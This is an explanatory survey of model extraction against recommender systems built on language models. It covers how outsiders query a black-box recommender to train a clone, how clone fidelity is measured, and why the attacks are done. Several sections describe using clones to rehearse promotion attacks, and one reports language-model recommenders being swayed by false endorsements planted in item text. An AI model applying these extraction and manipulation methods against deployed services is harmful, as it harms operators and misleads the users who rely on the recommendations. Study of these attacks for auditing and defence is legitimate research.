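# Cloning black-box recommender systems built on language models

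## What a language-model recommender is and what cloning one means

A recommender system selects items for a person, such as films, products, songs or job advertisements, from a catalogue too large to browse. Some newer systems use a large language model to make the selection. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The operator steers the model with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before each user's input and hidden from users. Someone who collects enough of the system's recommendations can train a second model to give much the same answers, which computer scientists call model extraction. The deployed system is the original and the imitation is the clone, though research papers mostly call them the "victim" and the "surrogate". The original is a black box to the person copying it, who can see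 its answers but not its weights (the learned numbers inside it), its prompt or its training data.

### From a history to a ranked list

Most of the research concerns next-item recommendation, which uses the ordered list of a person's past choices to predict the next one. Suppose a viewer on a film service has watched *Alien*, then *Blade Runner*, then *The Terminator*. The recommender takes that sequence and might return the ranked list *Aliens*, *Total Recall*, *RoboCop*. Formally, the history is a sequence s = [i₁, …, i_T]. The system estimates the probability that each item in its catalogue will be i_{T+1} and shows the k most likely, called the "top-k list". Researchers test such a system by holding back the last item of a real history and checking how high the system ranks it.

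An ID-based recommender identifies each item only by a number. *Alien* might be item 412, and the system has no record that it is a horror film set in space. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction. A lookup table turns each user and each item into a vector (a list of learned numbers), a scoring function such as the inner product compares the two vectors, and the system ranks the items by score. Sequential versions such as SASRec, a common baseline, run a neural network over the user's history. The network learns from logs that people who chose item 412 often go on to choose item 97. It has no data to learn from for an item that nobody has clicked yet, but it can only return items that are in its table.

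A language-model recommender takes a customer's history as text and writes its recommendation as text, so it can interpret the title of a film that no customer has watched yet. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) separates these systems from "LLM-enhanced" ones, in which a language model only prepares descriptions or user profiles for a conventional recommender. Cloning an enhanced system is closer to cloning an ID-based one, because the conventional recommender makes the final choice. The survey lists ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon among the companies that use language models somewhere in their recommendations.

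### Prompting a general model

The cheaper way to build a language-model recommender is to take a general model and instruct it in a prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the model each user's history and a set of 20 candidate items, and asked it to rank the candidates. A real service would use a faster, cruder search to pick the candidates, since running a language model over a whole catalogue takes too much computation. They also tried adding a worked example to the prompt. Because examples from other users might only add noise, they made one from the user's own history by cutting it short and giving the next item as the right answer. With GPT-3.5 on a film data set, the example raised NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that rewards placing the right item near the top, from 42.9 to 45.8. SASRec, trained on the same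 data set, reached 78.9.

Two of their findings matter to anyone copying such a system. Shuffling the history barely changed the ranking, but moving the right item to the end of the candidate list made it clearly worse. The answer therefore depends on an ordering that the user never sees. An operator can reduce this effect by ranking several shuffled copies of the list and merging the results, which adds another hidden step.

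Recommender prompts do not seem to need elaborate instructions. In *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025) compared 23 types of prompt across 12 models and 8 data sets and found that for strong models, simple prompts often beat complex ones at lower cost. So a hidden prompt may well be short and ordinary, though the comparison covered only prompts that use no information from other users.

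Stronger models have narrowed the gap with ID-based systems without closing it. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation*, asked GPT-5.4 to pick the next film from 20 candidates. It was right in 38.4% of its valid answers, close to the 39.3% of the ID-based model BERT4Rec. But only 62.4% of its answers were valid; the rest were malformed or named something outside the candidate set. Counting those as misses lowers its accuracy to 24.0%. Surprisingly, the much weaker GPT-3.5 named something outside the candidate set only 3% of the time in the 2023 study. The way each team worded its prompts and matched titles probably explains more of this difference than the models do. An operator could also check each answer against the list and ask again if it is invalid.

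Prompted recommenders are also used outside shops and streaming services. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats shopping assistants, résumé screening and paper selection as one task, in which a model picks the best option from a pool. In these cases a written request replaces the user's history.

### Fine-tuning on interaction data

The other way is to train the model further on records of what users chose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer prepares pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt containing a user's history and y is the desired answer, usually the item the user chose next. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise the average of log p_θ(y | x), the log-probability the model assigns to y.

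P5, an early system introduced in *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), is a single model trained on five families of recommendation tasks written as text. It represents items as strings such as "item_7391", which it handles as four fragments, and produces a list using beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at once. P5 therefore falls between the two kinds of recommender, because it is a language model but predicts the next item largely from item numbers.

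*TALLRec* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA the titles of items a user had liked and disliked, plus the title of one new item, and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the user would like the new item. Training fitted on a single consumer graphics card because it used LoRA, which keeps the existing weights fixed and trains small added matrices. After 64 training examples the model reached an AUC of 0.675 on films, where 0.5 is random guessing. Conventional sequential models trained on the same 64 examples stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. With more data the results are closer. Zheng and colleagues adapted TALLRec to choose among 20 candidates and found it slightly behind the best ID-based model on films (37.1% against 39.9%, counting invalid answers as misses) and far ahead on music (41.7% against 27.2%).

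Fine-tuning also affects which items a recommender favours. Direct preference optimization, a common second stage, trains the model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. *SPRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that this concentrates recommendations on the most popular items. The paper's remedy, also called SPRec, uses the model's own earlier predictions as the rejected answers, so that items it over-recommends are recommended less. A faithful clone has to reproduce such biases as well as the good recommendations.

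### What the model receives

A fine-tuned model still gets an instruction with each request, so both designs include a hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues divide the request into a background statement, a task description, the user's history and the candidate set. The first two are the same for every user. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, also count example histories as part of the prompt. With invented wording, the request for the viewer above might look like this.

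| Part, in order | Content | Where it comes from | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | "You pick films for a streaming service." | System prompt | Nothing |
| Task | "Name the three titles this viewer would enjoy most, best first." | System prompt | Nothing |
| Example history | *Heat*, *Ronin*, *Collateral*, then *The Town* | System prompt | Nothing |
| User's history | *Alien*, *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* | The service's logs | The films, but not how many of them the operator includes |
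| Candidate set | 20 film titles | A cheaper search over the catalogue | Only titles that reach the answer |
| *The model's answer* | *Aliens*, *Total Recall*, *RoboCop* | The model | All of it |

The operator's software joins these pieces before the model runs. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing enforces a boundary between the operator's instructions and the user's text. The paper adds that developers increasingly treat system prompts as intellectual property.

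An outsider who copies this service copies its search and its language model together. If *Predator* never appears in the answers, the search may never have retrieved it, or the language model may have ranked it low, and the outsider cannot tell which from the answers alone.

### Copying behaviour and recovering weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, defined model extraction as using black-box access to a model f to learn a model f̂ that closely approximates or even matches it. In some of their cases "matches" was literal. A logistic regression with d input features has d + 1 unknown parameters, and the commercial services they examined returned a confidence value, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)), with each prediction. Undoing that function gives w·x + β, a linear equation in the unknowns w and β, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for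 all of them. The team copied two such models on Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees on the service BigML with 1,150 and 4,013. The copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. (The originals were models that the team had trained in its own accounts.)

A recommender that returns three titles gives no such equations, and the language model behind it has billions of weights. Cloning one means copying its behaviour by training another set of weights until the answers agree. The clone can be smaller than the original. It is judged by its fidelity, which is how closely its answers match the original's, right or wrong, so recommending better films than the original lowers its fidelity.

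Copying a model's behaviour is also distinct from recovering its training examples and stealing its prompts, two attacks that *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) lists alongside it. For a recommender, stealing the hidden prompt can be a step in copying behaviour, since the prompt shapes the answers to be copied.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) names the 2016 work of Tramèr and colleagues as the first model extraction attack, although that work drew on older learning theory, including Lowd and Meek's method for learning linear classifiers from labels alone. Later attacks targeted image classifiers and text models, and one attack on services built on the language model BERT succeeded even with random strings of words as queries. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*,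 Yue, He and colleagues (2021) extended model extraction to sequential recommenders, all of them ID-based. They write of "stealing" weights, but their procedure trains new weights to reproduce the original's ranked lists. Language models were first used in this line of work as a tool for the attacker. In *LLM4MEA*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) had one play a user clicking through an original that was still ID-based. PUDA, a method by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), is the first in this line of work to target a language-model recommender with an unknown prompt.

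### What the outsider is assumed to have

Security researchers call such assumptions a threat model. The four studies use different threat models, and the differences determine how far each result applies to a real service.

| Study | Original | What the outsider sees | Data the outsider holds | Query budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Classifiers on prediction services | Labels with confidence values; in a harder variant, labels only | Whatever the service itself discloses | As few as possible; 650 to 4,013 in the cases above |
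| Yue and colleagues | ID-based recommender | Top-100 list, no scores | No user histories or popularity figures; the type of model, in the main setting | A fixed number of input sequences |
| Zhao, Jing and colleagues | ID-based recommender | Top-100 list, no probabilities | Titles and categories of all items; in one variant, short histories from a few users | A set of generated click sequences |
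| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Language-model recommender | Recommended items, no token probabilities | A share of real user histories, 20% in the experiments | Limited; one query for each altered history |

Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to clone a model when they used only its labels, without confidence values. People who clone recommenders face the same difficulty unless the operator also sells access through a programming interface. Zhou and colleagues note that such interfaces may return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens as well as text.

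Some of the assumptions are generous to the outsider. Anyone can read the titles in a shop, but a fifth of all user histories is much harder to get. Zhao, Wang and colleagues justify partial access by pointing to Amazon, where some buyers leave reviews, but a streaming service doesn't publish comparable data. The outsider may also be limited in how they can query the system. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the outsider submits any input they like, from indirect ones, in which the input is processed first. An ordinary account on a film service allows only indirect queries, because the outsider has to make the service log *Alien* and *Blade Runner* to find out what it recommends after them.

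### Why anyone clones a recommender

The first motive Tramèr and colleagues gave for copying a model was financial. In 2016, some services let a model's owner charge for predictions (Google set a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000), and a customer who could copy the model for less than the price of using it would stop paying. A cloned recommender could likewise serve as a free substitute, and a rival would get the benefit of the original's tuning without needing its logs. A clone that works from titles may be worth more than an ID-based one, which is limited to the item numbers of one catalogue, because it might also be useful on another catalogue. Some of what TALLRec learned from films, for example, carried over to books.

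The motive for cloning that recommender researchers have pursued furthest is to have a private place to test attacks. A seller who wants a product to rank higher cannot try thousands of variations on a live platform without expense or notice, but can try them on a clone and then use the best one on the platform. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2023) calls extraction a universal attack because almost any other attack can be prepared on the clone. Yue and colleagues used theirs to test two forms of manipulation, adding items to a real user's history and inserting fake users into the training data. With language-model recommenders, attackers can also change an item's wording. Tang and colleagues found that models including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often passed over the best option for a slightly worse one that carried a false endorsement or a sales pitch.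 The gains from a clone can still be small in absolute terms. In the PUDA experiments on Amazon beauty products, the rate at which five very unpopular items reached users' top ten roughly quadrupled, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or about one list in 2,500.

A clone may also help someone learn about the people in the training data, which for a recommender would mean their viewing and buying histories. Many techniques for inferring whether a person's record was in a training set, or what it contained, work better with access to a model's weights, and a clone has weights that can be examined. The evidence comes mostly from simpler models. Tramèr and colleagues recovered significant information about individual training points from one type of classifier, which stores some of those points. Yue and colleagues and the PUDA team tested their clones on promoting items, so their results are little evidence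 of whether a clone would reveal anyone's history.

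## Measuring how closely a clone matches the original

A claim to have cloned a recommender needs separate figures for the clone's fidelity to the original and its accuracy in predicting what people choose, because a clone can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Accuracy and agreement

Two common accuracy scores use the hidden last item of each test history. The hit ratio, HR@k, is the share of histories for which that item appears in the top k. NDCG@k also accounts for the item's position. A hidden item at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1) if r is at most k and zero otherwise, and NDCG@k is the average of these scores over all histories. A hidden item ranked third scores 1 for HR@10 and 1/log₂4 = 0.5 for NDCG@10.

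Neither formula mentions the original. For fidelity, Yue and colleagues defined

Agreement@k = |B_k ∩ W_k| / k

where B_k is the set of items in the original's top k and W_k is the set in the clone's. If two top-10 lists share six items, Agreement@10 is 0.6. With language-model recommenders, the tester has to match titles before counting, since "Aliens" and "Aliens (1986)" are the same film.

A clone can be as accurate as the original while often making different recommendations. One of Yue and colleagues' clones of an ID-based recommender for beauty products had a hit ratio of 50.5%, slightly above the original's 49.4%, but its Agreement@10 was only 0.357. The choice of measure also matters for general chatbots. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of cloning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter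 one. The six ranked differently depending on whether the clones were scored on task ability or similarity to the original.

Agreement@k ignores the order of items within the list. Rank-biased overlap (RBO), a measure that Webber and colleagues proposed for comparing search engines, gives more weight to the top. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give a formula equivalent to

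RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

where A_d is Agreement@d and p, the "persistence", is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller p puts more of the weight on the first few items. The sum runs over lists of unlimited length, so a tester who sees only ten items has to estimate the rest, usually by assuming that the agreement at rank ten continues.

Six shared items give two top-10 lists an Agreement@10 of 0.6 whether they fill ranks 1 to 6 of both lists or ranks 5 to 10. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) distinguishes the two cases. If the shared items appear in the same order in both lists and agreement stays at 0.6 beyond rank 10, RBO with p = 0.9 is 0.81 in the first case and 0.34 in the second. The difference matters when users look only at the first few recommendations.

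A clone that answers only "Yes" or "No" for each item produces many ties, unlike one that outputs a ranked list of titles. Corsi and Urbano showed that breaking ties by item number inflates RBO, because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists.

### Agreement by chance

Two lists can also share items by luck. If a clone picked k of N items at random, each item in the original's list would have a k/N chance of being in the clone's list too, so the expected Agreement@k is k/N. For ten items from a candidate set of 20 that is 0.5. For ten items from a catalogue of 4,058 it is about 0.0025. The usual correction rescales agreement A so that chance scores 0 and identical lists score 1:

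corrected agreement = (A − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

Correcting for chance overlap reduces an Agreement@10 of 0.6 to 0.2 with the candidate set of 20, but leaves it at about 0.6 with the catalogue. Kuncheva proposed this correction in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* to check whether a program that selects variables for a statistical model picks the same ones each time it runs. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) writes her index as (oN − k²) / (k(N − k)), where o is the number of shared items, k is the length of each list and N is the number of items to choose from. Two lists of 10 from the candidate set that share six items score (120 − 100)/100 = 0.2.

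A single request also provides almost no evidence when the candidate set is small. A random list of ten from 20 candidates shares six or more items with the original's list about a third of the time. Averaging over several hundred requests would reliably separate an overlap of 0.6 from the 0.5 expected by chance, but the agreement corrected for chance would still be only 0.2.

The agreement expected by chance depends on N, the number of items the systems were choosing between, which papers do not always make clear. Yue and colleagues measured accuracy by ranking 101 items for each user, the hidden item and 100 random ones. If they computed agreement on the same 101 items, chance would give an Agreement@10 of 0.099, whereas over all 54,542 beauty products it would give 0.0002. Their weakest clone scored 0.043, which is below chance for 101 items, even though it found the hidden item far more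 often than chance would. The agreement figures therefore probably cover the whole catalogue. N is harder to determine for an outsider testing a live service, who cannot see which candidates the service's search step chooses.

Even with the right N, the correction wrongly assumes that every item is equally likely to be recommended. Almost any system will recommend the fourth film of a series to someone who has watched the first three. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, studied the same problem in general language models answering multiple-choice questions. They measured how much more 72 models agreed on 14,042 questions than independent models would. The excess agreement was large when the definition of "independent" allowed only for each model's overall accuracy. When it also allowed for some questions being easier than others, most of the excess disappeared,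 and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough definition can explain away any pattern of agreement. No single correction for chance is therefore the right one, and a tester has to say which explanations other than copying the comparison rules out.

### When the original disagrees with itself

Before judging a clone, the tester has to measure how closely the original's own answers to the same request match each other. A language model usually chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answer may change when a request is repeated, whereas an ID-based recommender normally returns the same list until its owner retrains it. Operators can turn off random sampling by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues,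 2026) cites earlier measurements in which commercial services still varied somewhat.

Motger, Franch and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, asked ten general chatbots for 20 apps that serve a given purpose, repeating each request ten times. The average rank-biased overlap (RBO, p = 0.9) was 0.678 between lists from the same model and 0.430 between lists from different models. Commercial models were more consistent (0.804) than open ones (0.594). Llama 4 Scout, the least consistent, had an overlap of only 0.500 between its own lists, while GPT-5.3 Chat and Claude Opus 4.6, from different companies, had an overlap of 0.602 with each other. A near-perfect copy of Llama 4 Scout could therefore score lower against the original than two models score against each other without any copying.

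The type of request mattered as much as the model. For music streaming apps, self-overlap averaged 0.905 and overlap between models averaged 0.789. For font-changing apps, the figures were 0.298 and 0.045. A few well-known apps dominate music streaming, and any model will recommend them. A tester should therefore measure self-overlap on the same requests used to test the clone rather than take it from a general benchmark.

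Jack and colleagues at the company Unusual found similar instability in assistants that search the web before answering. They put 50 commercial questions to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking each one 30 times in one day at each of two reasoning settings. They measured Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard score of J corresponds to an agreement of 2J/(1 + J).

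| Comparison | Jaccard | Equivalent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same question | 0.50–0.61 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Different companies' models, same question | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Same model, question reworded with the same meaning | 0.288 | 0.45 |
| Same model, question made narrower or moved to another region | 0.135 | 0.24 |

Changing "best CRM" to "top CRM" (CRM is software for managing customers) altered the recommendations about as much as switching to another company's model. Part of the variation may come from the measurement, because two language models extracted the recommended brands from each answer, and their lists for the same answer had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.65 to 0.67. Still, a fair test must give the clone and the original exactly the same wording, and an outsider cannot see the operator's part of the prompt.

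A clone can agree with the original more often than the original agrees with itself, so self-agreement is not a ceiling, though researchers often treat it as one. If the original puts *Aliens* first 60% of the time and *Predator* first 40% of the time, two runs of the original will have the same first item with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A clone that reproduces the 60–40 split exactly will also agree with the original 52% of the time, but a clone that always puts *Aliens* first will agree 60% of the time. Agreement@1 therefore ranks the cruder copy higher. Asking both systems each question several times and comparing how often each item appears avoids this problem. This uses more of the query budget, but a sample of the test requests is enough.

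### Baselines

A recommender built without access to the original's answers may still agree with it well above chance. Reports of successful cloning should therefore also state how closely a few such recommenders agree with the original.

The simplest baseline is a list of the most popular items, the same for everyone. *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (Di Palma, Merra and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a list had an HR@10 of 15.2% on the film data set MovieLens-1M, against 21.5% for BPRMF, a conventional recommender trained on the ratings. These figures measure accuracy, but popularity should also affect agreement between the clone and the original, especially if fine-tuning has pushed the original towards popular items.

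An auditor can test an untuned copy of the clone's base model with a plain prompt to measure how much of the agreement existed before the clone learned anything from the original. This can be a lot if the original and the clone come from the same model family. If the auditor does not know the original's base model, they can test several. Jo and colleagues' results suggest including unrelated models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement among them shrank to noise, because there were no other models to show which answers were peculiar to that group. It reappeared as they added other companies' models.

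The third baseline is a model trained on public interaction records without any queries to the original. *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes how LLM recommenders tend to memorise which item directly followed which in the training data, then recommend the same successors to new users. Two models trained on the same public log can therefore agree because both learned that buyers of one shampoo then bought a particular conditioner. If a service has no public log, the closest substitute is data from a similar shop, which makes a weaker baseline.

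With invented figures for a catalogue of 4,058 items, a full set of results might look like this.

| System compared with the original | Agreement@10 |
|---|---|
| Random list | 0.0025 |
| Ten most popular items | 0.15 |
| Untuned base model | 0.30 |
| Model trained on public interactions | 0.45 |
| Clone | 0.60 |
| The original, asked again | 0.70 |

The chance correction also works with any of these baselines. If b is the baseline's agreement with the original and S is the original's agreement with itself, the clone has closed (A − b)/(S − b) of the gap between b and S. This fraction is 0.86 with the random list as the baseline. With the model trained on public interactions, it is (0.60 − 0.45)/(0.70 − 0.45) = 0.6, which is a better estimate of what the queries contributed.

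If two systems leave out the same items, that is only weak evidence that one was copied from the other. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared commercial recommendations from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and found that the models tended to miss the same lesser-known brands but differed in which of the available brands they promoted.

### Clones with equal scores and different behaviour

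Agreement is an average, so clones with the same average can differ a great deal. Two clones that each share six of ten items with the original may share as few as two with each other. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) examined how much equally faithful clones can differ, but they studied classifiers, not recommenders.

Researchers trained small neural networks on US census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, had a job, or had stayed in the same home for a year. They cloned each network in two ways, then made variants of each clone by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units, with 5,000 variants at each setting. With one cloning method, the variants gave the same answer as the original network for more than 91% of people in all three tasks. With the other, agreement was mostly above 85%.

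Two further measures capture differences that the average hid. "Ambiguity", the share of people for whom at least one variant gives a different answer from the reference model, ranged from 20% to 100% across the tasks. "Discrepancy" is the disagreement rate of the most divergent variant. For variants with the fewest units switched off, it was 8–10% on income, 4–5% on employment and close to zero on moving home. The variants also differed in how equally they treated Black and white people.

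Discrepancy is more useful than ambiguity to someone with a single clone. Ambiguity counts a person if any one of 5,000 variants disagrees, so it can be very high even when each variant is wrong about hardly anyone. In the task about moving home, ambiguity reached 100% while discrepancy was near zero. The variants were all made by perturbing one clone, so separate cloning runs might differ more or less than these variants did. For a recommender, the practical response is to train several clones and report agreement for different groups of users and for popular and unpopular items. Otherwise, an auditor checking whether a service treats two groups differently could get an answer that depends on which clone they trained.

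A clone can also give the same answers as the original for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open language models can stand in for closed ones when researchers want to explain the closed ones' behaviour. The study used eleven general models from four families, trained separately, so none was a clone of another. The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read. For each model and question, the team recorded the log-odds of "yes", which measure how strongly the model favours that answer. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the log-odds moved. A larger change means the model relied more on that sentence.

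The median r² between two models' log-odds was 0.718 (r² is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for). It was 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, which indicate the models' reasons. But part of the agreement on answers arose because both models were often right. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that shared a correct answer. When both models answered correctly, they could agree more on reasons than on answers. So the overall figures exaggerate how much more the models agree on answers than on reasons.

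Looking inside the models did not help much. Attention patterns, which show which parts of the text a model draws on, were very similar across the open models (a median r² of 0.904 for one way of averaging them). But one model's attention patterns barely predicted which sentences affected another model's answer (a median r² of 0.005 or less). A clone's internal workings may thus be a poor guide to the original's, even when the two look alike.

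A tester can apply the deletion method to a recommender without using probabilities. They would remove *Alien* from the viewer's history, ask both systems for recommendations again and check whether the same titles drop out of both lists. This tests whether the clone reacts to altered histories as the original does, which ordinary agreement misses and which matters most for a clone meant for rehearsing manipulation. No study covered here reports such a test on a cloned language-model recommender.

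### Memorised benchmarks

The training data of language models may include the data sets that researchers use to test them. MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings by 6,040 users, is the most common example. If an original and its clone have both memorized what a user watched next, their recommendations will match whether or not cloning took place.

Di Palma and colleagues tried to extract the data set from nine general models by showing them some of its records and asking for more. GPT-4o gave the correct title for 80.8% of the film numbers and reproduced 9.4% of the interactions between users and films. It also recommended far better than BPRMF on the same data, with an HR@1 of 28.0% against 4.1%. Within a model family, models that recalled more also tended to recommend better, but there were clear exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B recalled only 2.1% of interactions, the least of all nine,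 yet had a higher HR@1 (22.9%) than Llama 3.1 405B (19.8%), which recalled 8.3%.

Later tests found much less recall of individual users. In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026), Colacicco, Guida and colleagues ran an automated search for better prompts on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and recovered up to 26% of film records but less than 0.1% of user records and ratings. The earlier study had reported 11–13% of user records and about 6% of interactions for the same two models, so the estimates depend heavily on the method. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a test closer to real recommending, in which each model was given all but the last item of a user's history and asked for that item. On MovieLens-1M, three open models got it right for 0.03% to 0.22% of users.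 On books and beauty products, measured recall was zero.

Memorizing the hidden item can inflate Agreement@1 by at most the share of requests on which both models have memorized it. That limit is negligible at 0.2%, but could be several percentage points for a pair of models like GPT-4o. In a top-10 list, one memorized item adds at most 0.1 to the agreement on that request. The limit does not cover inflation from more general knowledge, such as which films the same people tend to rate highly, which these recall tests would not detect.

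Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, measured how memorized test data affects accuracy by deliberately leaking it to a model. They trained the open model Vicuna-7B further on 10% of a benchmark, including part of the test data, and built recommenders on it. For one design, BinLLM, AUC on MovieLens-1M rose by 29.3% for test pairs in the leaked data and by 2.6% for the rest. On Amazon books the rises were 11.1% and 1.0%. Adding unrelated data to the leak made the results erratic, with TALLRec's score falling by 11.7% on films and rising by 6.2% on books.

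None of these studies compared an original with a clone, so the size of memorization's effect on agreement is unknown. A tester can limit the effect by using histories and items from after both models were trained, or by separating test pairs the models could have been trained on from those they could not, as Zhang and colleagues did. If neither is possible, the clone's base model before tuning gives a rough check, because it has memorized the same data as the clone but was not trained on the original's answers.

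## Choosing what to ask the original

A clone learns from the original's answers, so the outsider's queries determine which parts of the original's behaviour it can learn. If every query to a film service concerns science fiction, the training data contain nothing about what the service recommends to people who watch only musicals. The clone will still make recommendations for those viewers, but they will be guesses or come from its base model's earlier training.

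Yue and colleagues measured how much the choice of histories matters for ID-based recommenders. They made two clones of a BERT4Rec model trained on data from the games store Steam, using the same training procedure and 5,000 invented histories for each. Agreement@1 with the original was 0.199 for the clone trained on histories of random games and 0.708 for the clone trained on histories built from the original's own recommendations.

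### How much one answer reveals

An answer that can take M different forms carries at most log₂ M bits of information. A single item from a catalogue of 4,058 carries at most log₂ 4,058, or about 12 bits. An ordered top-10 list can take 4,058 × 4,057 × … × 4,049 forms, so it carries at most about 120 bits. Only about 22 of those bits, log₂(10!), come from the order of the ten items, and the rest come from which items are on the list.

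| Answer | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| "Yes" or "No" about one item | 1 bit |
| One item from 20 known candidates | 4.3 bits |
| One item from 4,058 | 12 bits |
| Ordered top 10 from 20 known candidates | 39 bits |
| Ordered top 10 from 4,058 | 120 bits |
| Ordered top 100 from 54,542 | about 1,570 bits |

Real answers carry much less information than these maximums. If the outsider could have guessed that all ten titles would come from the 200 most popular films, the list carries at most 76 bits. When the recommender uses a language model, some of those bits are random, because the model may draw a different list next time. A useful query therefore has an answer that the outsider cannot predict but that the original gives consistently.

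The ceiling on information per list also shows why nobody recovers a language model's weights this way. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each come to 112 billion bits, and recovering them would take more than 900 million top-10 lists even if every list carried the maximum information.

Zhao, Jing and colleagues varied the original's list from 10 to 200 items and found that the clone agreed with the original more as the list grew longer. In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods waste the information in rank positions, and they train the clone to give more weight to the top of each list. But their weights follow the same formula for every list, so they add no information about the original beyond the order of its items.

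Query budgets in this literature are larger than they look. Yue and colleagues count a whole history as one query, but the original returns a top-100 list after every item in it. Their histories were 50 items long for Steam and beauty products and 200 for films, so a budget of 5,000 yields roughly 250,000 lists, or a million for films. For the beauty catalogue, 250,000 lists could contain at most about 390 million bits of information, while a table of 64 numbers for each of the 54,542 products takes only about 110 million bits to store. Yet the clones of the beauty recommenders reached an Agreement@10 of only 0.29 to 0.43, so most of the lists must have repeated one another or given the clone little it could use.

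### Asking about real users

The outsider with the most data can ask about real people. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System*, assumed that the outsider holds 10% of the original's training histories, perhaps from stolen accounts. Their three main originals, BPR, NCF and LMF, are ID-based and store a learned vector for each user instead of reading a history, so the outsider cannot invent a user. Each query is a real user's ID, and the answer is that user's top 50 items. For films, this comes to only about 300 queries.

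The team also tried giving the outsider the histories of other customers of the same shop, which a competitor with similar stock might have. This table shows the average agreement across the three originals, measured on the top 50 of the whole catalogue.

| What the clone learned from | Films | Groceries | Steam games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the original's histories | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Those histories and the original's answers | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
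| Those histories and other customers' histories | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| All three | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Querying the original added almost nothing for films. The average film user had rated about 165 titles, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that such long histories already contain nearly everything the original's lists could show. Queries helped much more for grocery shoppers, who averaged 32 purchases, and Steam users, who averaged 12. The top row is the baseline without queries, which any clone has to beat.

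The 0.96 on Steam is probably due in large part to popular games. For NCF, the histories alone gave an agreement of 0.85, which suggests that the original recommends mostly the same games to everyone. Zhu and colleagues did not report how well a simple list of the most popular games would have matched the original.

They also compared their approach with that of Yue and colleagues on three recommenders that do read histories, all trained on films. The older method uses no real data and was allowed up to 30 times as many queries. With SASRec as the original, it reached an agreement of 0.513, against 0.617 for theirs, but real histories without any queries had already reached 0.568. For the other two originals, STAMP and GRU4Rec, adding the original's answers to the real histories left agreement unchanged to four decimal places. The comparison therefore mostly measures the value of having real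 data.

### Expanding a small sample

An outsider with a few real user histories can use them to generate more. *Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Liu, 2024) does this with 1% to 10% of the original's data, and the clone never trains on those real histories. The method first checks, at each step of each real history, whether the user's next choice was in the original's top 100. From the cases where it was, a small model learns which of the listed items users tend to pick. A second model learns to predict whether the next choice will come from the list or from elsewhere in the catalogue. Together, the two models build new histories item by item, adding either one of the original's recommendations or a random item each time.

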